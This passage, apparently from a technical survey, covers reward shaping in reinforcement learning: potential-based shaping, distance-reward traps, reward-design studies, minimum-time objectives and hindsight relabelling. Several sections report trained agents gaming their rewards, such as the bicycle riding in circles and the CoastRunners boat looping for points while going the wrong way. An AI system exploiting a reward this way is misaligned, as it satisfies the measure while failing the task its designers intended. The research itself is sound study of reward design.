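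The method learned faster than the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the two where the labels were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task, it also beat a dense reward designed by people. Adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward, instead of using it as a potential, interfered with learning on three tasks. In a separate door-opening test, the robot still learned to optimise the sparse reward when every label was wrong. The kitchen tasks had the most accurate labels, but learning there was slower and less reliable, probably because the robot and its surroundings were more complex.

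A learned potential changes during training, but the extra rewards along a trace still cancel if each state's potential stays the same between entering and leaving that state. But such shaping no longer corresponds to one choice of starting values. Stored experience also contains rewards calculated from old potentials, so Müller and Kudenko recalculate those rewards after each update. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that the relationship between the shaping's rate of change and the learner's stability is still unresolved.

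### The same optimum can still give a worse controller

The theorem covers only the policies that are best under the reward, which may differ from the policy a learner has found when training stops. Koprulu and colleagues point out that when data are limited and the Q-values inaccurate, the extra rewards can bias the learner towards following the potential. They use this bias by training at first with a discount factor of zero, so that the robot moves to wherever the potential is highest, and then raising the discount factor to the task's own value. If training stopped before the discount factor reached that value, errors in the potential could carry over into the final policy.

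Forbes and colleagues found a case where preserving the best policy made the learned policy worse. They used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that learners usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. This bonus can change the best policy, for instance by making dangerous states attractive because they are unfamiliar. They tested three earlier methods that prevent this change, two of which use potentials. One of these two lets the bonuses accumulate and subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. None of the three methods did better than the unmodified bonus. Forbes and colleagues' own method, which corrects the bonus only when it would change which action is best, outperformed the unmodified bonus.

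## What do other shaped rewards make the controller optimise instead?

If the extra rewards are not potential-based, their total generally depends on the route, so it becomes part of what the controller maximises. A distance reward, for example, can give a slower route a higher total reward than a faster one.

### Distance is not time

A robot starts 10 m from its goal. A smooth path curves around the goal at a constant distance and ends in a fast, straight stretch. The direct route crosses rough ground, which slows the robot. The reward at each step is minus the robot's distance from the goal, measured halfway through the step. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, and there is no discounting.

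| Route | Distance on each step (m) | Steps | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 | 6 | 55 |
| Rough ground | 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 30 |

Under the minimum-time reward, the smooth path has a return of −6 and the slower route −8, so the smooth path is better. Under the distance reward, their returns are −55 and −30, so the robot should take the slower route. The sum of distances is the number of steps times the average distance, so a lower average can outweigh two extra steps.

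Discounting doesn't reverse the result, because the robot on rough ground is closer to the goal on each of the first six steps. Adding a penalty for each step reverses it only if the penalty is above 12.5, which is more than the largest distance on either route. If the reward were the reduction in distance on each step, which is potential-based when there is no discount, both routes would earn the same total of 10.

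### Traps behind walls and just short of the target

Suppose the robot is 2 m from the goal but behind a wall. Going around the wall takes it through distances of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m before it arrives. The distance penalties on this detour total 53, while waiting behind the wall adds a penalty of 2 per step. In an episode of 26 steps or fewer, waiting is better. In an endless task, the detour is better at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.95 its total discounted penalty is 41.8, compared with 40 for waiting forever.

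Even when the detour is better, a learner may not find it, because the first steps away from the wall only lower the return. Waiting is then a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied this problem with a reward based only on where a trace ends, which is 1 at the goal and minus its distance from the goal anywhere else. Ending at the goal still earns the highest reward, so failing to get there is a failure of learning. In two simulated mazes, PPO with this reward never reached the goal.

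The remedy runs the policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each run gets more reward for ending near the goal and for ending far from where the other run ended. The update usually leaves out the run that ended closer to the goal, unless it succeeded. If both runs tend to end behind the same wall, the method pushes the policy away from that spot. With it, PPO found the goal in all five repetitions of both maze experiments.

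A distance reward also offers little for closing the last small gap to the goal. Suppose a robot holds a peg 1 cm above a hole and receives a penalty of 0.01 per step for the distance, or 2 over 200 steps. If inserting the peg has a 30% chance of causing a scrape with a penalty of 10, the expected penalty of 3 exceeds the 2 that insertion avoids, so the best policy is to hover. A bonus of more than 1 for inserting the peg would make insertion the better policy.

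### Bonuses that a controller can collect repeatedly

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Ng, Harada and Russell used this example to motivate their shaping theorem, since a potential-based reward would subtract on one half of the circle what it had added on the other.

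Suppose the bonus is 1 per metre of progress, with no penalty for moving away, and the goal is 1,000 m away. Riding there earns 1,000. A circle with a radius of 10 m brings the bicycle 20 m closer on one half and takes it 20 m further away on the other, so each lap earns 20. After 50 laps the bicycle has earned as much as it would have by reaching the goal, and it can keep going. But riding straight towards the goal earns about three times as much per metre travelled, so the best policy under this bonus is to ride almost to the goal and circle there. If the controller circles near the start in this simplified version, the reward is flawed and the learner has also failed to find the best policy.

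OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The trained program instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The researchers used the game's own score, which was a poor measure of finishing the race, and added no shaping term.

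*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests a test for such loopholes. The designer takes a trace with the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two traces. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour, and more training won't remove it.

### One-time rewards for subgoals

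A designer can prevent loops by giving each bonus only once. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) calculated how much computation these bonuses save. They counted sweeps of value iteration, each of which updates every state once. Values start at zero, and positive values spread outwards from a rewarded state by one step per sweep.

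Zhai and colleagues give the example of a 4-by-4 grid with walls, where the start is 8 steps from the goal. With a reward only at the goal, it takes 8 sweeps before the values lead the controller all the way there. They then added two checkpoints that the controller can enter only once per episode. The values now have to spread only from each checkpoint to the one before it, so the number of sweeps falls to 3, the length of the longest gap. Every route in this grid passes both checkpoints in the same order, and the controller still takes the shortest path.

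If different routes pass different checkpoints, the controller may not take the shortest path. Suppose every checkpoint and the goal give a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. A short route has a checkpoint at step 3 and reaches the goal at step 6. A long route has checkpoints at steps 2, 5 and 8 and reaches the goal at step 11. The short route has a discounted return of 1.40 and the long one 2.38. The short route is better only if the goal reward is above about 5.1. Zhai and colleagues proved their results for deterministic worlds with equal bonuses, and found the same trade-off between learning speed and path length in gridworld experiments with Q-learning and three deep learning methods.

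In another example, the controller can collect a large bonus repeatedly by staying in a state beside the goal. It earns more reward by never reaching the goal, as the walking robot does when its goal bonus is too small.

A small version of *Pac-Man* shows the difference between the two kinds of bonus. The player wins by eating every food pellet before being caught by a ghost. Zhai and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, and used Q-learning to train policies with different bonuses for eating a pellet and for surviving a step. The table shows how often the learned policy won after a given number of training episodes.

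| Food bonus | Survival bonus | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The food bonus mainly sped up learning. With 1,000 episodes of training, the policy almost never won without the bonus, but by 2,500 episodes the difference in win rate was only about two percentage points. Pellets don't come back, and every win requires eating all of them, so the player can't collect more food bonus by delaying a win. It can collect more survival bonus that way, and the survival bonus led it to concentrate on dodging the ghost, which eventually caught it. This is an example of the survival bias described earlier.

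### The rewards that designers write

Researchers working on self-driving cars make similar mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 had shaped the reward, for instance by rewarding the car for staying in the centre of its lane or steering straight. They examined eight of these 13 in detail, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

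Knox and colleagues also compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. Suppose a car on a 1 km trip gets a reward of 1 per metre and a penalty of 100 for crashing. Crashing halfway returns 500 − 100 = 400, while staying parked returns 0. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do this calculation. They left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

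A larger penalty ranks the two outcomes correctly, but it still implies an acceptable rate of crashes. With a penalty of 100,000, the car in this example should drive as long as it crashes less than once per 100 km. The strictest of the nine published rewards implies an acceptable crash rate about 2,000 times the one Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. A designer might keep the penalty low because a car that is penalised heavily for crashes early in training may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

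Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design rewards for a gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

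Although the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. 53% of the submitted rewards failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under the submitted reward did worse than the best policy under the sparse reward. Most participants had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up.

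One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent at the food earns 0.7 more per step than one waiting at the water, and it becomes thirsty after about ten steps on average, so it gains about 7. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, earning 1.3 less per step than if it had waited, or 11.7 less in total.

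A reward can also work well with one algorithm and fail with another. One reward in the study led to 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with double DQN, a version of deep Q-learning, but only 107 with A2C, an actor-critic method. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning did with them. When they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

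They conclude that 68% of the participants they could assess had overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. Their criterion was broad, because it counted anyone who had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the submitted reward suited the algorithm the participant had chosen. The comparison of algorithms is stronger evidence, although it covers only one small task. Among 107 rewards that participants had written, the sparse reward worked best with both PPO and A2C.

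Language models make some of the same mistakes when they write rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python and trained PPO on them. One common error was "reward flooding", in which the agent collects bonuses without completing the task. Another was reward code that misinterpreted the information the environment provides. In a gridworld with a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with the model's first reward.

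Wang and colleagues then trained an agent briefly with each reward, checked for warning signs such as a high return with few successes, and asked the model to revise its code. On a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with the revised rewards. But only the revision prompt described common errors. When they added this advice to the first prompt, the benefit of revision varied across three models and two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from warning the model about common errors.

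### When the extra terms are real aims

Some shaped rewards change the objective on purpose, because a passenger also cares about comfort or a battery-powered robot has to save energy. Knox and colleagues distinguish such aims from hints about how to drive. If fuel is weighted correctly, using a little more to avoid a crash improves the total outcome, and so does saving fuel when nothing else is at stake. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so a controller that gives up safety or time for it makes the outcome worse.

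*Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2026) describes a shaped reward for a 6,000 kg robot that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. The reward includes a penalty for each step, a bonus for progress that becomes a penalty when the robot moves away from the goal, and a penalty for running out of time far from the goal. Twelve further terms concern how the robot moves, such as penalties for hard acceleration and for changing turning direction when the robot already faces the goal. The researchers state that most of these terms aren't potential-based and that they intentionally favour smooth motion without oscillation.

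One term rewards forward speed while the robot faces the goal but doesn't penalise it when the robot faces away, so it has the same one-sided form as the bicycle's bonus. The penalties for each step and for turning discourage circling, but whether they are large enough depends on the weights. In tests on asphalt and loose soil, the robot stopped with a typical error of 3–4 cm. The system also has a separate wheel controller and a rule that prevents the robot from turning near the goal, so this result doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

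A reward term that describes a real aim may still be unnecessary for the task. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) studied the common practice of penalising speed when a robot has to reach a position and stay there. They trained PPO on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadcopter and moving a robot arm. Without any speed penalty, the robot learned to arrive, brake and stay in every task. Large penalties generally reduced the success rate and the time spent at the target.

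A reward for position alone can teach braking because a robot that overshoots spends more time away from the target and earns less. The controller still needs to observe the robot's speed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if nothing outside the controller damps the motion, no smooth policy based only on the current position can make the robot settle at the target. They also found that a moderate speed penalty helped a different method, which uses a known model to optimise a whole trajectory numerically. This may explain why the penalty is common in robotics. A speed penalty also makes sense when the designer wants slow motion for safety or comfort.

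### Why a weighted sum may not mean "reach the goal at least cost"

Often the designer wants the lowest-cost policy that reaches the goal and avoids hazards. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) calls this the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. The usual approach is to maximise the goal reward minus a weight w times the cost, but the paper gives an example in which no value of w solves the problem.

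An agent starts at A or B with equal probability and has two choices at each.

| Start | Choice | Result | Goal reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Goal | 10 | 10 |
| A | Right | Another goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | Left | Goal | 20 | 30 |
| B | Right | No goal | 0 | 0 |

The agent should go left from both A and B, which always reaches a goal at the lowest cost. At A, left scores higher if 10 − 10w > 20 − 20w, so w must be above 1. At B, left scores higher if 20 − 30w > 0, so w must be below 2/3. No weight satisfies both conditions.

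A limit on the average cost doesn't solve the problem either. With a limit of 20, the average cost of the correct policy, the agent earns more goal reward by going right at A, and left at B only two thirds of the time. It then misses the goal on one run in six.

The example depends on one goal having twice the reward of another. If every goal gave a reward of 20, any positive weight below 2/3 would produce the right policy. So and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable reward exists, but argue that finding it requires knowing the best policy in advance. With equal goal rewards, the designer needs to know only how high the cost of a necessary route can be. The penalty for dead ends raises the same difficulty. Setting the goal reward very high to be safe makes differences in cost a tiny part of the return, so errors in the learner's estimates can hide them.

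RC-PPO, So and colleagues' own method, adds two things to the state: the remaining cost budget and a marker for whether the agent has entered a hazard. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal safely before the budget runs out. The method trains one policy for many budgets, then searches for the smallest budget with which the agent succeeds from its current state. It therefore needs no weight to balance reaching the goal against reducing cost.

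So and colleagues compared PPO with RC-PPO on a pendulum that has to swing upright with a weak motor. With a weight of 0.1 on cost, PPO always succeeded, at a cost of 97.7, but with a weight of 10 its success rate fell to 31%. RC-PPO always succeeded at a cost of 35.3, by taking longer and building up energy in repeated swings. They also trained PPO with 75 combinations of weights, and none matched RC-PPO's balance of success and cost. PPO may not have found the best policy for every combination, so these results may reflect the limits of PPO as well as those of weighted sums.

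The theory behind RC-PPO assumes each action has only one possible outcome. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the problem to random environments, where the controller must reach the goal safely with at least a specified probability. In experiments, its algorithm had lower costs and fewer failures than earlier methods. The condition it uses to certify that a policy meets this probability is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may reject a lower-cost policy that meets the requirement.

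## Which objective produced better controllers in direct comparisons?

A shaped reward whose best policy is wrong for the task can still produce a better controller than the true objective, because a learner with a sparse reward may stop far short of the best policy for that reward. To find out which problem matters more, researchers train the same algorithm on different rewards and score all the controllers on the same measures. Learners usually improved faster with a shaped reward, but its effect on the final controllers was much less predictable.

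### One reaching arm, three rewards

Vasan and colleagues compared the distance, contact and minimum-time rewards on the simulated arm described at the start. The task had an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one. They trained 30 policies with each reward using soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions, and kept its settings the same throughout.

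The arm learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also gave the most variable results. Each finished policy then ran for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. The minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

Vasan and colleagues also scored the policies on rewards they hadn't trained with. On the distance reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well as the distance-trained ones on the easy task and better on the hard one. On the contact reward, they beat the contact-trained policies on both tasks.

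On the hard task, the distance-trained arms were therefore slow because the learner failed to find a faster policy that would have earned more under the distance reward, not because that reward favoured slowness.

### What changed besides the reward

The three versions of the task differed in more than their reward. Only the minimum-time version ended an episode on arrival and required the fingertip to be nearly still. After a time-out in this version, the researchers moved the arm to a new starting position, kept the same target and continued the episode, adding a penalty for the time a reset takes. For example, an arm that times out three times, after 100 steps each time, loses 20 steps to each reset and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385.

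A short calculation suggests that these other differences matter. The researchers reported undiscounted returns, but SAC itself used γ = 0.99. Suppose an arm arrives after T steps and stays in the target. Counting from the step after arrival, its discounted contact return is

γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + … = 100γ^T

and its minimum-time return is 100γ^T − 100. The returns differ by a constant, so the two rewards rank such arms identically, leaving aside SAC's bonus for varied actions. The objective alone therefore can't explain why the contact-trained policies did worse on the contact reward.

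Ending the episode on arrival gives the arm more practice at reaching and less at holding still. An arm that needs 50 steps to reach the target makes one reach in a 1,000-step episode and holds still for the other 950 steps. If arrival ends the episode, the arm makes 20 reaches in 1,000 steps. The constant penalty may also have helped exploration, as it did for Koenig and Simmons' learner.

The arm must learn to brake to meet the stopping condition. This may explain why the minimum-time policies stayed in the target longest, even though their training episodes ended on arrival. The condition also makes the minimum-time score a harsh test for the other policies, which struggled to slow down enough at the target.

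Vasan and colleagues didn't test a fixed-length task with a reward of −1 outside the target and 0 inside, which would have helped separate these effects. Their results favour the minimum-time version of the task as a whole, but don't show how much the constant penalty contributed.

### Counting chance successes before training

Vasan and colleagues also tested whether chance successes before training predict how well a learner will do on a minimum-time task. They had an untrained policy take random actions for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached the goal.

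The count depended strongly on the time limit. A short limit can cut off an attempt that would have succeeded, while a long one can leave the robot stuck in an unhelpful position. In the minimum-time version, a time-out doesn't end the task, so a designer can change the limit without changing the goal. The researchers recommend tuning the limit like any other setting of the learning algorithm.

They then trained SAC with several time limits on the two reaching tasks and on two versions of a task in which the robot swings a ball into a cup. SAC learned better with time limits that led to more successes by chance.

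They derived a rule of thumb from these results that 10 successes in 20,000 random steps should be enough. SAC learns from batches of 256 stored steps, so if one stored step in 2,000 reaches the goal, about one batch in eight contains a success. The right threshold could differ for a learner that uses another batch size or reuses rare successes better.

#### Four physical robots

The researchers used this rule to choose time limits for four robots, which learned from camera images with no earlier training.

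| Robot | What counts as reaching the goal | Chance successes in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | A bean bag fills over 12% of the image | About 13 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | A red target fills over 1.5% of the image | 14 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot | A green note fills at least 20% of the image | 19 | 100,000 |
| Vector mobile robot | A charger symbol is centred and fills about 25% of the image | 11 | 160,000 |

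All four robots learned their tasks, with five runs each. Vasan and colleagues say the training took two to three hours, but Vector needed 4.4 hours of movement, not counting resets and battery charging. All four tasks met the threshold at suitable time limits, so these runs support the rule but don't test whether it predicts failure.

On the two arms, the researchers also tried a shaped reward that rose as the target filled more of the image, especially near the centre. The minimum-time policies again stayed on target longer than policies trained with the shaped reward, but they were only marginally faster, so the large difference in speed appeared only in simulation.

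### A cart-pole where only the cost changed

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) isolated the effect of the reward more cleanly. On a physical cart-pole, their controller has to swing the pole up from hanging down and balance it near the centre of the track. They train it with a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and they write the rewards as costs.

Both cost functions assign 0.01 to a normal step and 1 to hitting the end of the track, which ends the episode. The time-optimal cost is 0 when the pole is raised and the cart is near the centre. Near the centre, the shaped cost falls gradually from 0.01 to 0 as the pole rises. The algorithm, episode length and termination rule were the same for both.

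| | Shaped cost | Time-optimal cost | Time-optimal cost with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Episodes before the best policy | 93 | 162 | 72 and 107 |
| Steps to swing up and stabilise | 66 | 68 | 67 and 60 |
| Average tilt while balancing | 1.6° | 2.2° | 1.6° and 1.5° |

The first two columns give averages over the successful runs. With the time-optimal cost, most of the delay came before the first success. Four runs first reached the goal around episodes 45, 70, 145 and 210, and then improved quickly. The fifth never reached it in 300 episodes. Adding one recorded success from a good controller to the initial data made learning as fast as with the shaped cost, although Lange and colleagues tried this only twice.

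The time-optimal cost is constant outside the goal and zero inside it, a form the arm experiment didn't include. Here it didn't produce a faster controller. The difference between 66 and 68 steps is too small to matter, since one policy took 59 steps in its first evaluation and averaged 76 in longer tests. This result is consistent with termination and the stopping condition having helped the minimum-time arm, but the machine and the algorithm were also different.

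The time-optimal policies balanced less steadily on average, though two of the four were about as steady as those trained with the shaped cost. The time-optimal goal set was wide. Its cost formula assigns zero cost to any step where the pole is within about 66 degrees of upright and the cart is near the centre, so holding the pole straighter than is needed to stay in that range does little to lower the total cost.

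#### Similar results in 2026

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two rewards for reaching a target orientation. Both gave 100 at the target. One also gave feedback on the direction and size of each move, while the other gave −1 per step. Averaged over five runs, the learner with the constant penalty improved more slowly but reached the same performance by the end of training.

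*WoVR* (2026) trained robot policies in a learned simulator and varied only the model that supplied the reward. Policies learned faster early in training when the model scored progress than when it only recognised success, but the final results were similar. Generating each batch of experience also took about three times as long with the progress model, so learning in fewer steps didn't necessarily save time.

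*DenseReward* (2026) added a learned progress score to the success reward. On simulated manipulation tasks, the combination matched or outperformed the success reward alone.

### Changing the reward during training

If a shaped reward mainly helps a learner find the goal, a designer can use it first and remove it later. Lange and colleagues did this in one run, switching to a time-optimal cost with a controller that could already balance the pole. They had stored the states at each step, so they could recalculate all the old costs under the new rule. After the switch, the controller swung the pole up more reliably, but its balance slowly got worse. They then restored the shaping only inside the goal set and later made that set much smaller.

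The final controller stabilised the pole in 46 steps instead of 71 and reduced the average tilt from 1.2 to 0.5 degrees. It also had 33 possible actions instead of three, a higher discount factor and a small added cost for using the motor. The extra actions alone, without further training, had reduced the figures to 64 steps and 0.8 degrees, so the change of cost function explains only part of the improvement.

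Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tried the opposite order. Their learner starts with a reward only for reaching the goal, and potential-based shaping comes later. On a simulated UR5 arm with random goals and obstacles, they compared four schedules:

| Schedule | Score |
|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 0 |
| Shaped throughout | 64 |
| Sparse, then shaped | 94 |
| Shaped, then sparse | 0 |

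The score of 94 came from switching a quarter of the way through training. Switching after one twelfth or one sixth of training gave 66 each time, almost the same as shaping throughout. The best of the three switching times beat both constant schedules on every task in the main results, but picking the best time after seeing the scores favours switching. On a lunar-landing task, one switching time scored 63 on average, while shaping throughout scored 140.

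Park and colleagues attribute the benefit to free exploration early in training, which gives the learner varied experience before the shaping begins. Using purely random actions in the first phase would test whether the sparse reward itself contributes anything. On the UR5 arm it probably contributed little, since the learner scored 0 with that reward alone.

The two studies may have had different results from removing a shaped reward because they removed it at different times. Park and colleagues removed it within the first quarter of training, perhaps before the arm could reach the goal, while Lange and colleagues waited until their controller worked. *AtomicRL* (2026) reports a similar effect of timing on long robot manipulation tasks. Dense rewards sped up learning while successes were rare but could later interfere with finishing the task, so the method gradually reduces their weight.

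### Dense rewards in twelve goal-conditioned tasks

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives the goal as an input, so one policy can serve many goals. Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, compared rewards on 12 simulated goal-conditioned tasks. In four of them, a robot arm reaches for a point or moves an object, and in the other eight, a robot hand turns a block, an egg or a pen. The sparse reward was −1 for each time step when the goal was not met and 0 when it was. Every learner reused failed attempts as successes for other goals, a technique that the next section explains.

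Their shaping used the potential

Φ = −(1 − γ^(d/η)) / (1 − γ)

where d is a measure of distance to the goal and η is an estimate of the distance covered per step. This is the discounted minimum-time return of a robot that arrives in d/η steps. They require the guess to be optimistic, so that Φ is never below the true optimal value. For example, if the goal is really 20 steps away and γ = 0.99, the true value is −18.2. A guess of 10 steps gives −9.6, which is allowed, and a guess of 30 gives −26.0, which isn't.

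With the main critic and an angle-based distance, shaping significantly improved learning on four tasks and made none significantly worse. With straight-line distance in the same formula, it improved learning on one task and harmed none. The default dense rewards, which aren't potential-based, did significantly worse than the sparse reward on all 12 tasks.

Valieva and Banerjee also used the raw distance as a potential, without converting it into a number of steps. This slowed learning significantly on six tasks, even though potential-based shaping preserves the best policy. They attribute the slowdown to violations of their optimism condition, but their estimates only partly fit this explanation. The raw-distance potential met the condition 56% of the time on one task where it slowed learning, and only 9% of the time on another where it did not slow learning significantly.

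Tuning may account for some of the benefit of angle-based shaping. The researchers chose η for its performance with the main critic. With a second critic and the same η, angle-based shaping significantly worsened performance on one task. The researchers also limited the critic's output range only in the angle-based version.

### Keeping the best reward instead of the sum

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, changed how the learner combines rewards. Instead of their discounted sum, it maximises the expected value of

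max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …)

With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, this objective is the same as discounted success. With a denser reward, it removes the incentive to wait in a rewarding state or keep returning to it, because collecting the same reward again adds nothing.

When the objective is the largest single reward, the best action can depend on the largest reward already received, so Veviurko and colleagues add that reward, adjusted for discounting, to the state. Suppose there is no discount and the learner has already received 6. One action gives 12 or 0 with equal probability, and another gives 9 or 7 with equal probability. The first is worth (12 + 6)/2 = 9, because the learner keeps its 6 if it gets 0, and the second is worth 8. Without the earlier reward, the first would be worth only 6, and the second would be better.

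*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed an earlier version without this memory. That version is correct only if nothing is random. In a maze where random actions sometimes replaced the learner's own, the earlier version's results were highly inconsistent, while the version with memory solved the task.

The main maze experiments placed rewards on cells at regular intervals along the shortest path, with larger rewards nearer the goal. When these cells were far apart, PPO and TD3, another actor-critic method, tended to settle for a smaller reward before the goal. Versions that maximised the best reward worked at all four spacings. On two of the robot-arm tasks that Valieva and Banerjee used, pushing and sliding a puck, ordinary TD3 failed to learn from the distance reward, but the maximum-reward version succeeded. Veviurko and colleagues didn't compare it with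 learners that reuse failed attempts.

They argue that the best policy stays the same as long as reaching the goal gives the highest reward. With discounting, however, the goal reward must also be large enough to make up for the delay. Suppose a robot receives 0.9 in a state 11 steps before a goal worth 1. At γ = 0.99, the goal is worth only 0.895 from there, so the robot gains nothing by continuing. The objective also ignores every reward except the best one, so it is unsuitable when the total matters, for example when each step uses fuel.

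### When each objective won

Shaped rewards helped most clearly when the learner rarely reached the goal by chance. They usually made learning faster, and on the cart-pole they also made it more reliable. A poorly scaled distance reward could still be worse than none, especially when the learner could already learn from failed attempts.

The minimum-time task produced the best final controllers for the arm when random actions reached the goal often enough and the arm had to stop at the goal. On the cart-pole, one demonstration made up for the lack of early successes. When researchers changed only the reward and trained for long enough, sparse and dense rewards often produced similar controllers.

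Switching from a shaped to a sparse reward worked once the controller could reach the goal. Maximising the best reward helped most when smaller rewards along the way would otherwise have led the learner to stop early.

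## How can a controller learn from a binary signal without a shaped reward?

If the controller takes the goal as an input, the learner can learn from a trace that misses its goal. Hindsight relabelling replaces the original goal with the state the trace reached, so the trace counts as a success. This gives a learner rewarded only for success a successful example to learn from in its first episode.

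### Relabelling a failed trace

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, introduced the method, usually abbreviated to HER. It needs an algorithm that can learn from old traces, such as Q-learning, and a rule that gives the goal achieved in each state. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner picks a goal and runs its policy towards it for one episode.
2. It stores every step with that goal and a reward, which is −1 outside the goal and 0 inside.
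3. It replaces the goal with one that the trace did reach, recalculates the rewards and stores the steps again.
4. It trains on a random sample of stored steps of both kinds.

The learner may swap the goal because the goal affects which actions the policy picks but not what those actions do.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the learner has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target. Suppose it starts at 00000 with the target 11111 and passes through 10000, 10100, 10000 and 11000 before ending at 11001. Every reward is −1. If 11001 replaces 11111 as the goal, the last reward changes to 0, and the learner learns that flipping the fifth bit of 11000 produces 11001. From many such examples, a neural network can learn to reach targets it has never seen.

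DQN solved the task only up to 13 bits (8,192 possible rows) without relabelling, but up to 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ rows) with it. A bonus for visiting new states wouldn't help much here, because there are far too many to visit.

An actor-critic method called DDPG was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or pick up a box. It failed all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. Relabelling also helped when the goal was the same in every episode, although the arm learned faster with varied goals. It worked best when each step was replayed with four or eight goals from later in the same episode. Performance fell with more than eight because too few of the stored steps kept their original goal.

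The researchers also tried several simple distance-based rewards. None solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. The researchers then transferred the picking policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with about 1 cm of noise in the observations, it succeeded in all five.

#### Goals that must match exactly

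Relabelling can remove the need to define how close to a goal counts as reaching it. If random noise affects n dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance ε of a goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ (Blier and Ollivier, 2021, *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*). In six dimensions, halving ε makes success 64 times rarer. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) rewarded the robot only when its observation exactly matched the goal observation. With camera images, an exact match almost never happens by chance, but relabelling a step with the observation that followed it always produces one.

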